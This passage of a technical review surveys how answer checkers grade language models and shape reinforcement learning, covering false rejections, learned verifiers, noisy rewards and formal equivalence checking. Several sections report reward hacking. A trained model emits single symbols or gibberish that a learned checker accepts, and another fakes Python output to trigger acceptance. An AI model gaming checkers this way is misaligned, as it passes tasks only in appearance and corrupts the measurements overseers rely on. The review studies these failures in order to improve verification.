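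These rules have little access to context. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, give the example of an angle written as 0.5π in the reference and as 90° in the answer. A parser that drops the degree sign would compare 1.57 with 90 and reject the answer. Similarly, a checker has to convert units to match "3 hours" with "180 minutes".

Rules can also accept wrong answers, which makes a checker unsound as well as incomplete. With a tolerance of 0.01%, the simpler checker accepts 10,001 when the reference is 10,000, which is an error if the problem asks for an exact count.

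Gupta and Joshi report that the four configurations in the audit accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same equivalent rewrites. Two configurations of one library gave different verdicts on half of them. A research team could therefore change its checker's recall substantially by changing one option.

Huang and colleagues measured recall on language models' answers to problems from four training datasets. They used GPT-4o's judgements as labels, which agreed closely with human ones. On a strong reasoning model's answers, three rule-based checkers each had precision above 99%, but their average recall was 86%, and it fell to 78% on the hardest dataset. Math-Verify's recall was lower for stronger models than for weaker ones. Huang and colleagues explain that stronger models solve more of the complex problems, whose answers are harder for rules to compare. On general science questions, Math-Verify's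 recall was only 47%.

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger figure. Of 226,000 answers that Prime Verifier had rejected, two language models agreed that 38.5% were correct, and a manual check of 200 of these found only one mistake. The 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers, not of all the model's responses, as the paper's abstract presents it. A checker that accepted 90% of correct answers and no wrong ones would produce the same figure if the model were right 86% of the time.

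### What a miss does during training

In reinforcement learning, the model answers each problem several times, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. A popular algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), calculates an *advantage* for each answer by subtracting the average reward for all the answers to that problem from the answer's own reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of those rewards. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative advantage become less likely.

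Suppose two of eight answers are correct. With a perfect checker, each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If the checker misses one correct answer, the other gets +2.65, but the missed one gets −0.38, the same as the wrong answers, so training discourages it. If the checker misses both, all eight rewards are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. If instead all eight answers are wrong and the checker accepts one, that answer gets +2.65, so training reinforces it.

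Xu and colleagues found that early in training, Prime Verifier accepted none of the model's answers on about half the problems. According to language-model labels, the model gave no correct answer on only 35% of the problems. By rejecting correct answers, the checker was therefore removing many of the hard problems from which the model could have learned.

Their remedy, TinyV, is a model with 1.5 billion parameters that takes a problem, its reference answer and another model's answer, and outputs "True" or "False". Xu and colleagues trained it on 159,000 examples, half of which contained correct answers. It runs only when Prime Verifier rejects an answer, so training takes just 6% more computing resources.

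Training with TinyV raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 51.8% to 54.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 57.2% to 60.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Most of these gains came from HardVerify-Math, a benchmark that Xu and colleagues built from problems whose answers are hard to check.

| Model and benchmark | Trained with Prime Verifier | Trained with TinyV added |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% |
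| Qwen2.5-7B, average of the other three | 49.5% | 49.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HardVerify-Math | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average of the other three | 55.3% | 56.9% |

The small gains measured on the other three benchmarks may understate the real improvement, because Prime Verifier graded those benchmarks and could have rejected correct answers in the forms that TinyV had rewarded. On the other hand, Xu and colleagues trained on 5,000 problems chosen because they had produced false rejections, so TinyV would probably help less with an ordinary training set.

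### When the model learns to fool the checker

A learned checker such as TinyV can recognize many answer forms that no rule covers, but a model in training may discover outputs that the checker wrongly accepts. Huang and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B with several rewards. In their hybrid checkers, a learned checker rechecks answers that Math-Verify has rejected. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks at the best point of each run.

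| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 41.0% |
| Math-Verify alone | 55.0% |
| Hybrid with a general 1.5B model | 57.3% |
| Hybrid with the same model, fine-tuned for checking | 55.6% |

The fine-tuned checker scored better than the general model on a fixed set of answers that Math-Verify had not accepted, with recall of 62% compared with 49% and precision of 73% compared with 68%. But after about 450 training iterations, the rewards it gave rose sharply while GPT-4o's ratings of the same kind of output fell. The model being trained had learned to answer with a single symbol such as "{" or with long stretches of gibberish, and its accuracy collapsed.

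The general model showed no such failure during training, but in a separate test, meaningless symbols fooled it 23.6% of the time. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model being trained was too weak to find this flaw, so a stronger one might find it.

xVerify, a learned checker that gives its verdict without first writing out any reasoning, did much better. The main attack patterns fooled its larger version at most 1.1% of the time, and during training its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. Huang and colleagues think that written reasoning gives an attacker more to manipulate. TinyV also answers directly, which may help it, but Gupta and Joshi point out that its false-acceptance rate is unreported. Better checking also doesn't guarantee much better training. In another study they cite, xVerify was far more accurate than Math-Verify but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.

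### Random errors

The simplest theory treats the checker's errors as random. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) defines J = r − f, where r is the average reward for a correct answer and f is the average reward for a wrong one. If J is positive, correct answers become more likely. If J is zero, the rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, and if it is negative, the model gets worse. In this theory, errors slow learning but do not change where it ends, as long as J stays above zero.

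By this measure, the lenient checker from the first table is better for training, with a J of 0.75 against 0.45 for the strict one. GRPO also divides by the spread of the rewards, which is larger for the lenient checker and so reduces its advantage. When the model is right 20% of the time, the lenient checker's learning signal is still about a fifth stronger. The strict checker is therefore worse for training if the errors are random, even though it is better for picking a single answer.

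Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on programming problems and randomly flipping the verdicts. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training.

| False-rejection rate | False-acceptance rate | J | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 20.8% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

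The two rows with J = 0.3 suggest that false rejections do less harm than false acceptances. The early stage of learning explains this better than the final stage does. At an accuracy of 12.8%, the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.19 with false rejections only and 0.44 with false acceptances only, and dividing by the smaller standard deviation gives a signal more than twice as strong. Rad and colleagues say the two rows support their result about the final stage, but that result predicts faster convergence when there are no false rejections.

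In other experiments, false acceptances mostly do more harm than false rejections, but the differences are small. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports that, for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a 10% false-rejection rate lowered average accuracy from 48.4% to 47.8%, while a 10% false-acceptance rate lowered it to 46.8%. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tests 25 combinations of the two rates. With 50% false rejections and 5% false acceptances, the best reward was 0.896, and swapping the rates gave 0.878. But with 50% false rejections and 15% false acceptances, the best reward was 0.860, and swapping the rates raised it to 0.886. Nearly all of these results come from single runs, and the paper warns against inferring a general preference for precision or recall.

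Noisy rewards can do more than slow learning. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark when the rewards for 40% of the questions were flipped, against 76% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped. Many training runs also penalize the model for moving too far from its starting point, and noisy rewards then lower final accuracy as well as slowing learning. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, so the more reassuring results may not carry over to other models.

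### Errors that follow a pattern

A model can learn to trigger or avoid a checker's error if the error depends on what the model writes. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* using sums of decimal numbers, which a program can check exactly. They added one error pattern at a time to a perfect checker and trained two models with each resulting checker.

When the checker rejected correct answers that contained a common formatting code, the models stopped using the code and reached almost the same accuracy as with perfect checking. Even a checker that rejected everything in English only delayed learning. The Qwen model switched to Chinese, and the OLMo model learned to produce text that the language detector misclassified.

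This is encouraging for sound checkers, whose only errors are misses. A model can learn to write in the forms they recognize. But if a benchmark uses the same checker, part of the model's improvement on it may come from the new format rather than better mathematics. The model also can't avoid misses if the checker recognizes none of the available forms. Egashira and colleagues note that a checker that rejects all answers in some domain gives the model nothing to learn from there.

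Systematic false acceptances did more damage. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the OLMo model's accuracy levelled off at 64%, compared with 86% under perfect checking. When the accepted word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The model wrote Python-like code followed by a made-up output, rather than just adding the word to a normal solution, so the reward reinforced a bad way of doing arithmetic.

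The initial error rate did not predict the outcome. When a checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance above or below the right one, training reached a plateau. Accepting wrong answers on only one side halved the initial errors but led to worse results, apparently because the model learned to consistently overestimate or underestimate. Using the perfect checker on every tenth step mostly fixed the plateaus, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step.

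### AIProver's graded reward

GRPO gets no training signal from a yes-or-no reward when every answer in a group fails, which is common when a model formalizes research mathematics. AIProver, which Jana and colleagues presented in October 2026, therefore gives partial credit. Its model writes a Lean theorem and proof, and the reward depends on whether the proof is complete and how much BEq+ can prove of the theorem's equivalence to the reference.

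| | Neither direction proved | One direction proved | Both directions proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof incomplete | 0.15 | 0.325 | 0.50 |
| Proof complete | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 to 1.00 |

Code that Lean rejects earns 0.05. The top reward varies with how close the proof's length is to that of the reference proof.

The original BEq+ gives a theorem that is slightly too weak the same verdict as an unrelated one. It also stops searching if it can't derive the candidate from the reference. In that case, Jana and colleagues try to derive the reference from the candidate, so that a candidate that is too strong can also earn partial credit.

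A correct rewording of an easy theorem may score 0.30 instead of at least 0.90 because of their rule against statements that automation can prove alone. They also halved the time limit for each proof attempt to 30 seconds, which speeds up scoring but may add misses.

Partial credit reduces the penalty for these misses, since a correct formalization with only one provable direction still earns 0.60. But it also creates odd incentives. A complete proof of a theorem that is too weak earns 0.60, more than the right theorem with an unfinished proof. A contradictory statement implies every reference, so a model could in principle earn 0.325 by writing such a statement and leaving its proof unfinished, which is more than it would get for a complete proof of an unrelated theorem.

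The last stage of AIProver's development included reinforcement learning with this reward. During that stage, the share of test problems with a complete and faithful formalization rose from 22.6% to 36.7%. Two language models judged faithfulness on this test, so the gain did not come only from learning which forms BEq+ accepts. That stage also included another kind of fine-tuning and further changes to the software around the model, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the reward.

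## Inconclusive verdicts and combinations of checkers

Every checker that stops early leaves some outputs without a proof either way, and someone has to decide how to count them. Suppose a checker grades 1,000 outputs. It proves 400 of them equivalent to their references, proves 400 different, and reaches no verdict on the other 200. At least 40% of the outputs are then equivalent, because the acceptances are certain. At most 60% are, because the rejections are certain too. If a is the accepted share and u is the inconclusive share, the true share p of equivalent outputs satisfies

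a ≤ p ≤ a + u.

The verdicts alone cannot narrow this range, since all or none of the 200 inconclusive outputs might be equivalent. The bound requires no assumption about recall, unlike the corrections for missed answers described earlier. It can also be used to rank systems, because System A certainly has more equivalent outputs than System B if A's lower end is above B's upper end. This is a strict test. If both systems have 20% inconclusive outputs, A's accepted share must be more than 20 percentage points higher than B's.

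### Scoring unknowns as wrong, right or absent

Most published scores are one end of this range. BEq+, by Poiroux and colleagues, returns "false" when every proof strategy fails, so an unknown counts as wrong and the score is the lower end, apart from a few false acceptances. Poiroux and colleagues acknowledge that the score underestimates accuracy, but they don't give an upper end. Their well-formedness test provides one, because every correct formalization passes it. For GPT-4o with 50 attempts per exercise, the BEq+ score was 23.4% and 70.1% of the outputs were well-formed. Human graders put the accuracy at 45.1%, near the middle of the range.

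SpotIt, by Klopfenstein and colleagues, instead counts unknowns as correct, so its score is the upper end of the range. We can find the lower end for the two models tested on Spider 2.0 by leaving out the accepted answers that SpotIt could not translate into constraints.

| Model | Published score | Range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 36.3% | 15.6% to 36.3% |
| OmniSQL | 22.2% | 8.9% to 22.2% |

GPT-5's published lead is 14 points, but the ranges overlap, so these verdicts do not show that it wrote more equivalent queries. Even the lower ends of the ranges may be too high, because they rest on treating a search of tables with up to five rows as a proof. On BIRD, where SpotIt supports about 95% of the answers it examines, the ranges are only about four points wide, but that is still more than the 1.3 points separating SpotIt's top four systems.

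Another policy is to leave the unknowns out. In the example with 1,000 outputs, this gives 400 out of 800, or 50%. This result is right only if the unknown outputs are correct as often as the rest, which is unlikely when a checker has more trouble with long statements.

Some researchers do report both the lower and upper scores. *VeriScale* (2026) adds adversarial tests to VERINA, Ye and colleagues' benchmark of Lean programs and specifications. With the original tests, the grader often could not determine whether a specification was right, so the upper and lower scores were far apart. The new tests narrowed the gap for every model and lowered GPT-5.5's specification score from 68.78% to 44.44%. This kind of range accounts only for outputs that the grader marks as unresolved. A wrong specification that passes every test counts as correct in both scores, so better tests can shift the whole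 range.

Recording why a verdict is missing also helps in choosing what to do next. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) re-examines 756 attempts at VERINA tasks and separates unresolved cases from unsupported ones, failed generations and errors in the grading software. A failed proof stays unresolved unless a concrete case shows that the specification is wrong. An error in the grading software calls for another run, and an unsupported feature calls for another tool. Allowing more time makes sense only if the search was still making progress.

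### A checker that derives its own references

FOL-Proof, which Clark and Katz presented in November 2026, checks translations of English sentences into first-order logic without a human-written reference. It derives possible readings of each sentence with a hand-built grammar of English. For "every student read a book", it produces two:

- For every student there is a book, possibly a different one each time, that the student read.
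- There is one book that every student read.

A fixed set of rules turns each reading into a formula and matches its predicate names with the model's, so that "Saw" and "see" count as the same predicate. Z3 then tests whether the model's formula is equivalent to any of the readings. There are four verdicts:

| Verdict | When FOL-Proof returns it |
|---|---|
| Certified | The formula is equivalent to at least one reading |
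| Not derivable | The search was complete, and the formula differs from every reading that the rules could translate |
| Abstain | The search was incomplete, the rules did not cover the sentence, or Z3 gave no answer |
| Invalid candidate | The formula is malformed, for example because it contains an undeclared variable |

Clark and Katz used these verdicts to filter translations for logic puzzles. Three small language models translated the premises and the question of each puzzle, and a conventional program then worked out the answer. Under the strict policy, the program answered only if FOL-Proof had certified every sentence. The table gives *coverage*, the share of questions answered, followed by *selective accuracy*, the share of those answers that were right.

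| Policy | ProofWriter | RuleTaker | PrOntoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First translation that compiles | 89.8%, 85.2% | 96.5%, 88.4% | 51.9%, 98.6% |
| Certified translations only | 25.5%, 100% | 70.2%, 100% | 56.7%, 100% |
| Certified if available, otherwise unchecked | 89.8%, 88.0% | 96.6%, 96.1% | 87.4%, 100% |

The perfect accuracy means little without the coverage, because a program can get high selective accuracy by answering only the easiest questions. Coverage is low partly because one uncertified sentence blocks a whole puzzle. On ProofWriter, FOL-Proof certified 77.8% of the benchmark's own correct translations and abstained on the rest. If sentences were certified independently at that rate, only 28% of five-sentence puzzles would be fully certified.

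The questions that passed were also easier than average. On the ProofWriter questions that both policies answered, the unchecked translations gave the right answer 92.7% of the time, compared with 85.2% overall. So about half of the rise to 100% came from answering easier questions, and the rest came from the certificates. On the other two benchmarks, this selection effect was small or absent.

### What a certificate assumes

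A certificate is a proof that the formula matches a reading from the grammar. It guarantees a correct translation only if every reading the grammar produces is one the sentence can have. Clark and Katz state this assumption, but their tests contain exceptions. FOL-Proof certified 42 PrOntoQA translations that rendered sentences of the form "As are not B" as "not every A is a B", whereas most people would understand such sentences to mean that no A is a B.

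On LongFaithCheck, a benchmark that Clark and Katz built from long sentences, ten of 702 certificates disagreed with the reference. Five involve real ambiguities, such as whether "some A likes every B" refers to the same A throughout. The other five resemble the PrOntoQA cases, with "some A is not P" taken to mean that no A is P. Clark and Katz note that accuracy rises to 100% if we treat all ten disagreements as ambiguities. That seems too generous, since they also say that speakers would not normally intend the "not" readings.

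A verdict of "not derivable" doesn't prove that a translation is wrong. FOL-Proof skips readings that its rules don't cover, so it could reject a correct translation of a skipped reading. This never happened among the 3,000 model translations of LongFaithCheck sentences, but that benchmark uses controlled English. Clark and Katz also prepared a separate version of the translation rules for each benchmark, with a language model's help, and tested it on benchmark cases. We should expect many more abstentions on ordinary prose, and perhaps some wrong rejections.

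### Three verdicts against a learned scorer

ACE, which tests for structure-aware equivalence, certifies both acceptances and rejections, so its verdicts fit the bound exactly. Yu and colleagues compared it with LeanScorer, which uses a language model to score how well each component of a Lean statement matches the English text and then combines the scores. In the table, both tools use GPT-5.6 Luna. The first three rows cover the groups of ProofNetVerif pairs described earlier. The last row covers 50 statements in which a small edit changed the meaning, for example by restricting a theorem about all groups to commutative groups.

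| Pairs | ACE: equivalent | ACE: inequivalent | ACE: inconclusive | LeanScorer accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 787 agreed equivalent | 58.6% | 31.9% | 9.5% | 81.4% |
| 340 disputed | 0.3% | 83.2% | 16.5% | 43.8% |
| 2,236 labelled inequivalent | 0.2% | 90.2% | 9.7% | 5.1% |
| 50 small changes of meaning | 0% | 74% | 26% | 42% |

ACE's range for the agreed pairs is 58.6% to 68.1%. It excludes the 100% that people's judgements would give, because structure-aware equivalence is stricter than their standard. A stronger prover does not fix this. Yu and colleagues got a range of 56.5% to 68.2% with Aesop, a conventional proof search program, so switching to the language model raised the lower end by two points and left the upper end almost unchanged. A range built from proofs can be narrow and still exclude the number that a benchmark's users want.

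LeanScorer accepted many more of the agreed pairs. Accepting a disputed pair was not always a clear mistake, because LeanScorer reads the English text, and ProofNetVerif's annotators had judged those translations faithful to it. Its acceptance of small changes of meaning is better evidence of a weakness. Yu and colleagues explain that a high score for the unchanged parts can outweigh one wrong part. With only 50 pairs, the true rate of such errors could be from about 28% to 56%, but even 28% would be a serious problem for a benchmark of near misses.

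LeanScorer estimated overall accuracy better than the original form of BEq+. Across the three ProofNetVerif groups, 23% of the pairs are agreed to be equivalent. LeanScorer accepted 27%, and BEq+ accepted 14.5%. But LeanScorer's false acceptances and false rejections partly cancel, and they would cancel less well if the system being evaluated were much stronger or weaker.

### Where only a model judge can reach

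Model judges need no formal reference, so they can grade formalizations of mathematics that nobody has formalized before. They can also compare outputs in languages that no equivalence checker supports.

In *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications*, Tagliaferro, Guindani and colleagues (2026) used a language model to translate requirements for robots into queries for UPPAAL, a program that estimates how likely a modelled system is to behave in a given way. Of the 72 queries, 25 matched the reference exactly (34.7%) and three did not compile. A model judge accepted 31 of the other 44, which raised the score to 77.8%.

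Some of these 31 differ from the reference only in ways that simple rules could handle, such as "A and B" for "B and A". Matching the others to the reference requires knowledge of the modelled system. For example, one query can check that a robot reaches its destination by testing its coordinates, and another by testing whether its navigation action has finished. The two agree only because of how the model of the robot works, so a checker given only the text of the queries could not prove them equivalent.

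Without the judge, we would know only that the accuracy lies between 34.7% and 95.8%. The judge's figure of 77.8% is much more useful if its verdicts are right, but they may not be. Gemini 3.1 Pro both wrote the queries and judged them. It accepted all 25 compiled queries that differed from the reference in a factory scenario, but only 3 of 12 in a transport scenario. It also had instructions to tolerate minor differences in time limits, so some accepted pairs may not be strictly equivalent. Tagliaferro and colleagues report no error rate for the judge against human graders.

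In Clark and Katz's tests on LongFaithCheck, the best of three small judges accepted 98.8% of correct translations but rejected only 49.9% of those with a single planted error. On PrOntoQA, the same judge rejected 98.4% of planted errors. The three judges have at most about seven billion parameters and are far less capable than current models, so their error rates are weak evidence of how a current judge would perform. However, LeanScorer's result with GPT-5.6 Luna suggests that newer models can still have trouble with small changes of meaning.

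### Combining checkers

A *cascade* runs a fast checker first and passes only the outputs it cannot settle to the next checker. If every checker proves its verdicts about the same relation, the combined verdicts are also proven, and adding a checker can only shrink the inconclusive share. Searching for proofs raises the lower bound on the share of correct outputs, and searching for counterexamples lowers the upper bound, so using both is usually better than doubling the time for one.

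Different kinds of proof search also complement each other. On Li and colleagues' 407 equivalent pairs, the search program alone accepted 266, and a language model's audited proofs covered 330. Running the search first and then the language model on the remaining 141 pairs would accept 341 in total, or 84%.

Stages of a cascade that test different relations can contradict each other. ACE would certify the account rule and its contrapositive as inequivalent, while a prover for logical equivalence would accept them, so the verdict would depend on which ran first. The structure-aware equivalence that ACE tests implies logical equivalence, so a cascade for logical equivalence can use ACE's acceptances but not its rejections.

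False acceptances also accumulate, because a wrong output passes if any stage accepts it. Three checkers that each accept 1% of wrong outputs could together accept up to 3%. A model judge in the last stage can add many more, so it is best to report proved acceptances separately from the judge's.

### What the last stage costs

Suppose a cascade grades the 1,000 outputs from the start of this section, and every output that enters a stage takes the time shown.

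| Stage | Outputs | Time per output | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting into a standard form | 1,000 | 0.1 s | 100 s |
| Short search | 400 | 10 s | 4,000 s |
| Long search | 200 | 600 s | 120,000 s |

The long search takes 33 hours, about 97% of the total, and the other two stages together take 68 minutes. Running the long search on every output would take a week, so the cascade is still much faster. Two hundred processors could finish the last stage in ten minutes, so for a single benchmark the time may not matter. But grading a million outputs this way during a training run would take almost four years of processor time, nearly all of it for the long search.

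A limit of 600 seconds is realistic, since Yu and colleagues allow that long for each pair and SpotIt has the same limit for each solver call. SpotIt's successful searches took under four seconds on average. When searches succeed that early, most of the time limit is spent on outputs that will stay inconclusive anyway.

Before running the long search on all 200 remaining outputs, we can try it on 20 of them chosen at random, which takes a little over three hours. If it settles only one, we should expect it to settle about ten of the 200. That would narrow the range for the whole set from 20 points to 19.

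People can then label a random sample of the remainder. Suppose they examine 50 of the 200 open outputs and find 20 correct. We estimate that 80 of the 200 are correct, which gives an overall accuracy of 48%, with a 95% margin of about 2.4 points either way. At five minutes per output, labelling the 50 takes about four hours. To get an equally narrow range from proofs, the long search would have to settle about 150 of the 200 outputs. The sample's range is not guaranteed, though, because it depends on chance and on the labellers' judgement.

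The sample has to be random because the shortest open outputs, or the first 50 in the file, could have a very different share of correct answers from the open outputs as a whole.

The people labelling the sample should also see some of the outputs that the checker proved different. If they had labelled only ACE's inconclusive cases among the 787 agreed pairs, the estimate could not have risen above 68.1%. Seeing a few dozen of the pairs that ACE proved different would have shown them that its standard was stricter than theirs.
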